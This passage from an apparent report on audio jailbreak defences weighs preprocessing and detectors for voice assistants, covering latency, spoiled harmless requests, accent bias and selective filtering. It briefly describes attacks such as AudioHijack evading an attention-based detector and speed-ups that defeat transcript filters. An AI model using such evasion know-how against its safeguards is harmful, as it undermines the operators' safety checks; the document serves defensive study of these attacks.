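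Speaker identity also needs a separate test. In Okocha and Grant's dialogue recordings, FocalCodec at 50 Hz had a lower word error rate than EnCodec at 3 kbps but twice the speaker equal error rate. The smallest WavTokenizer setting ranked first on an automatic score of sound quality, despite a 68.5% word error rate.

### Delay in live conversation

People usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns in a conversation. A voice assistant already needs time to detect the end of a question and begin its answer, and preprocessing can add to that wait.

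Processing audio while the user is talking adds little delay. Software can add noise to each sample as it arrives, so almost no work remains when the user stops. Six of the 17 codecs that Lee and colleagues compared can work on live audio, including EnCodec and Mimi but not DAC. Mimi processes 12.5 frames a second and can't code a frame until it is full, which causes a delay of up to 80 milliseconds, plus computing time.

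A preprocessing step that needs the complete recording can't start until the user has finished speaking, so all of its processing time delays the answer. AudioPure took 0.4 seconds to process a five-second recording. If that time grows in proportion to length, a 30-second request would be delayed by 2.4 seconds.

Transcription and resynthesis both add delay. On Islam and colleagues' hardware, Whisper base took 0.083 seconds to transcribe each second of English, and large-v3 took 0.44 seconds for each second of Bengali. At those rates, transcribing a five-second question would take about 0.4 or 2.2 seconds before speech synthesis could begin. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, and a recogniser that transcribes while the person is speaking could avoid most of the wait.

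Speed normalisation needs enough speech to estimate its pace. At 4 syllables a second, two seconds of speech contain only eight syllables. The software can either wait for a better estimate before processing the opening, which may delay the answer, or process the opening at a speed that later proves wrong. Slowing fast speech also gives an end-to-end model more audio to process.

Average delays can hide the slowest requests, so a tester should also report the delay for the slowest few per cent. A two-second pause in one conversation out of twenty may make people repeat themselves or talk over the answer.

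### Twenty spoiled requests for one attack

The number of harmless requests a defence spoils for each attack it stops depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is an attack and a preprocessing step spoils 2% of harmless requests. In every 1,000 requests, it would spoil about 20 harmless ones and stop at most one attack.

Even this comparison is biased in the defence's favour. If only a fifth of the attacks would have worked without it, a perfect defence prevents one harmful answer per 5,000 requests and spoils about 100 harmless ones. If it stops only half of those attacks, it spoils about 200 harmless answers for each harmful one it prevents. An attacker may also retry after a failure, whereas an ordinary user may give up.

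Preprocessing could still be worthwhile, because repeating a question about the weather is a small annoyance, while some harmful answers could do serious damage. A developer might accept 200 spoiled requests to prevent one such answer, but probably not to prevent a rude joke. Whether preprocessing makes sense also depends on how common attacks are on a given service. If 1 request in 10 were an attack, every 1,000 requests would include 100 attacks, and preprocessing would spoil 18 of the 900 harmless requests.

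A 2% loss of ordinary requests can be hard to notice. Someone who makes 50 requests a month would lose one on average and might blame the microphone. But if the losses fall mainly on people with a particular accent, those people may find the service unusable.

### Processing only suspicious audio

A detector can reduce these losses by sending only suspicious recordings through preprocessing. Suppose it flags 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. In the earlier example, it would flag about 50 of the 999 harmless requests. If preprocessing spoils 2% of those, about one harmless request is lost instead of 20, and the defence can still stop up to 90% of attacks.

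Fewer than 2% of the flagged recordings would be attacks, so the system should not refuse them all. Refusing all 50 harmless requests would do more damage than processing every recording, so a detector with this many false alarms is useful only if the system responds to flagged recordings with something milder than refusal.

The 2% figure may not hold for flagged recordings. Recordings with background music, unusual voices or poor microphones are more likely to be flagged, and preprocessing may also damage them more easily. If it makes 20% of the flagged recordings unusable, the loss rises from one request to ten, probably concentrated among the same users. A detector that treats synthetic speech as suspicious would regularly flag people who speak through a communication device.

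The detector also misses some attacks. In the example, 10% reach the model without preprocessing, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to increase that share, as AudioHijack did with the attention-based detector. Running a detector also takes time, even for the harmless requests it passes.

A detector for a simple edit, such as a speed-up, can use the limits of normal speech. Few people sustain more than about 8 syllables a second, so software could slow down only speech above that pace and leave almost all naturally fast speech unchanged. Attackers could still use milder speed-ups, but not the extreme ones that make speech hard for a transcript filter to process.

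*DENOASR* (Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) denoised only speech below an intelligibility threshold and narrowed the gap between men's and women's word error rates without making overall recognition worse. That rule could spare clear recordings from needless processing, but it would also leave a faint optimised perturbation untouched, because the speech around it remains clear.
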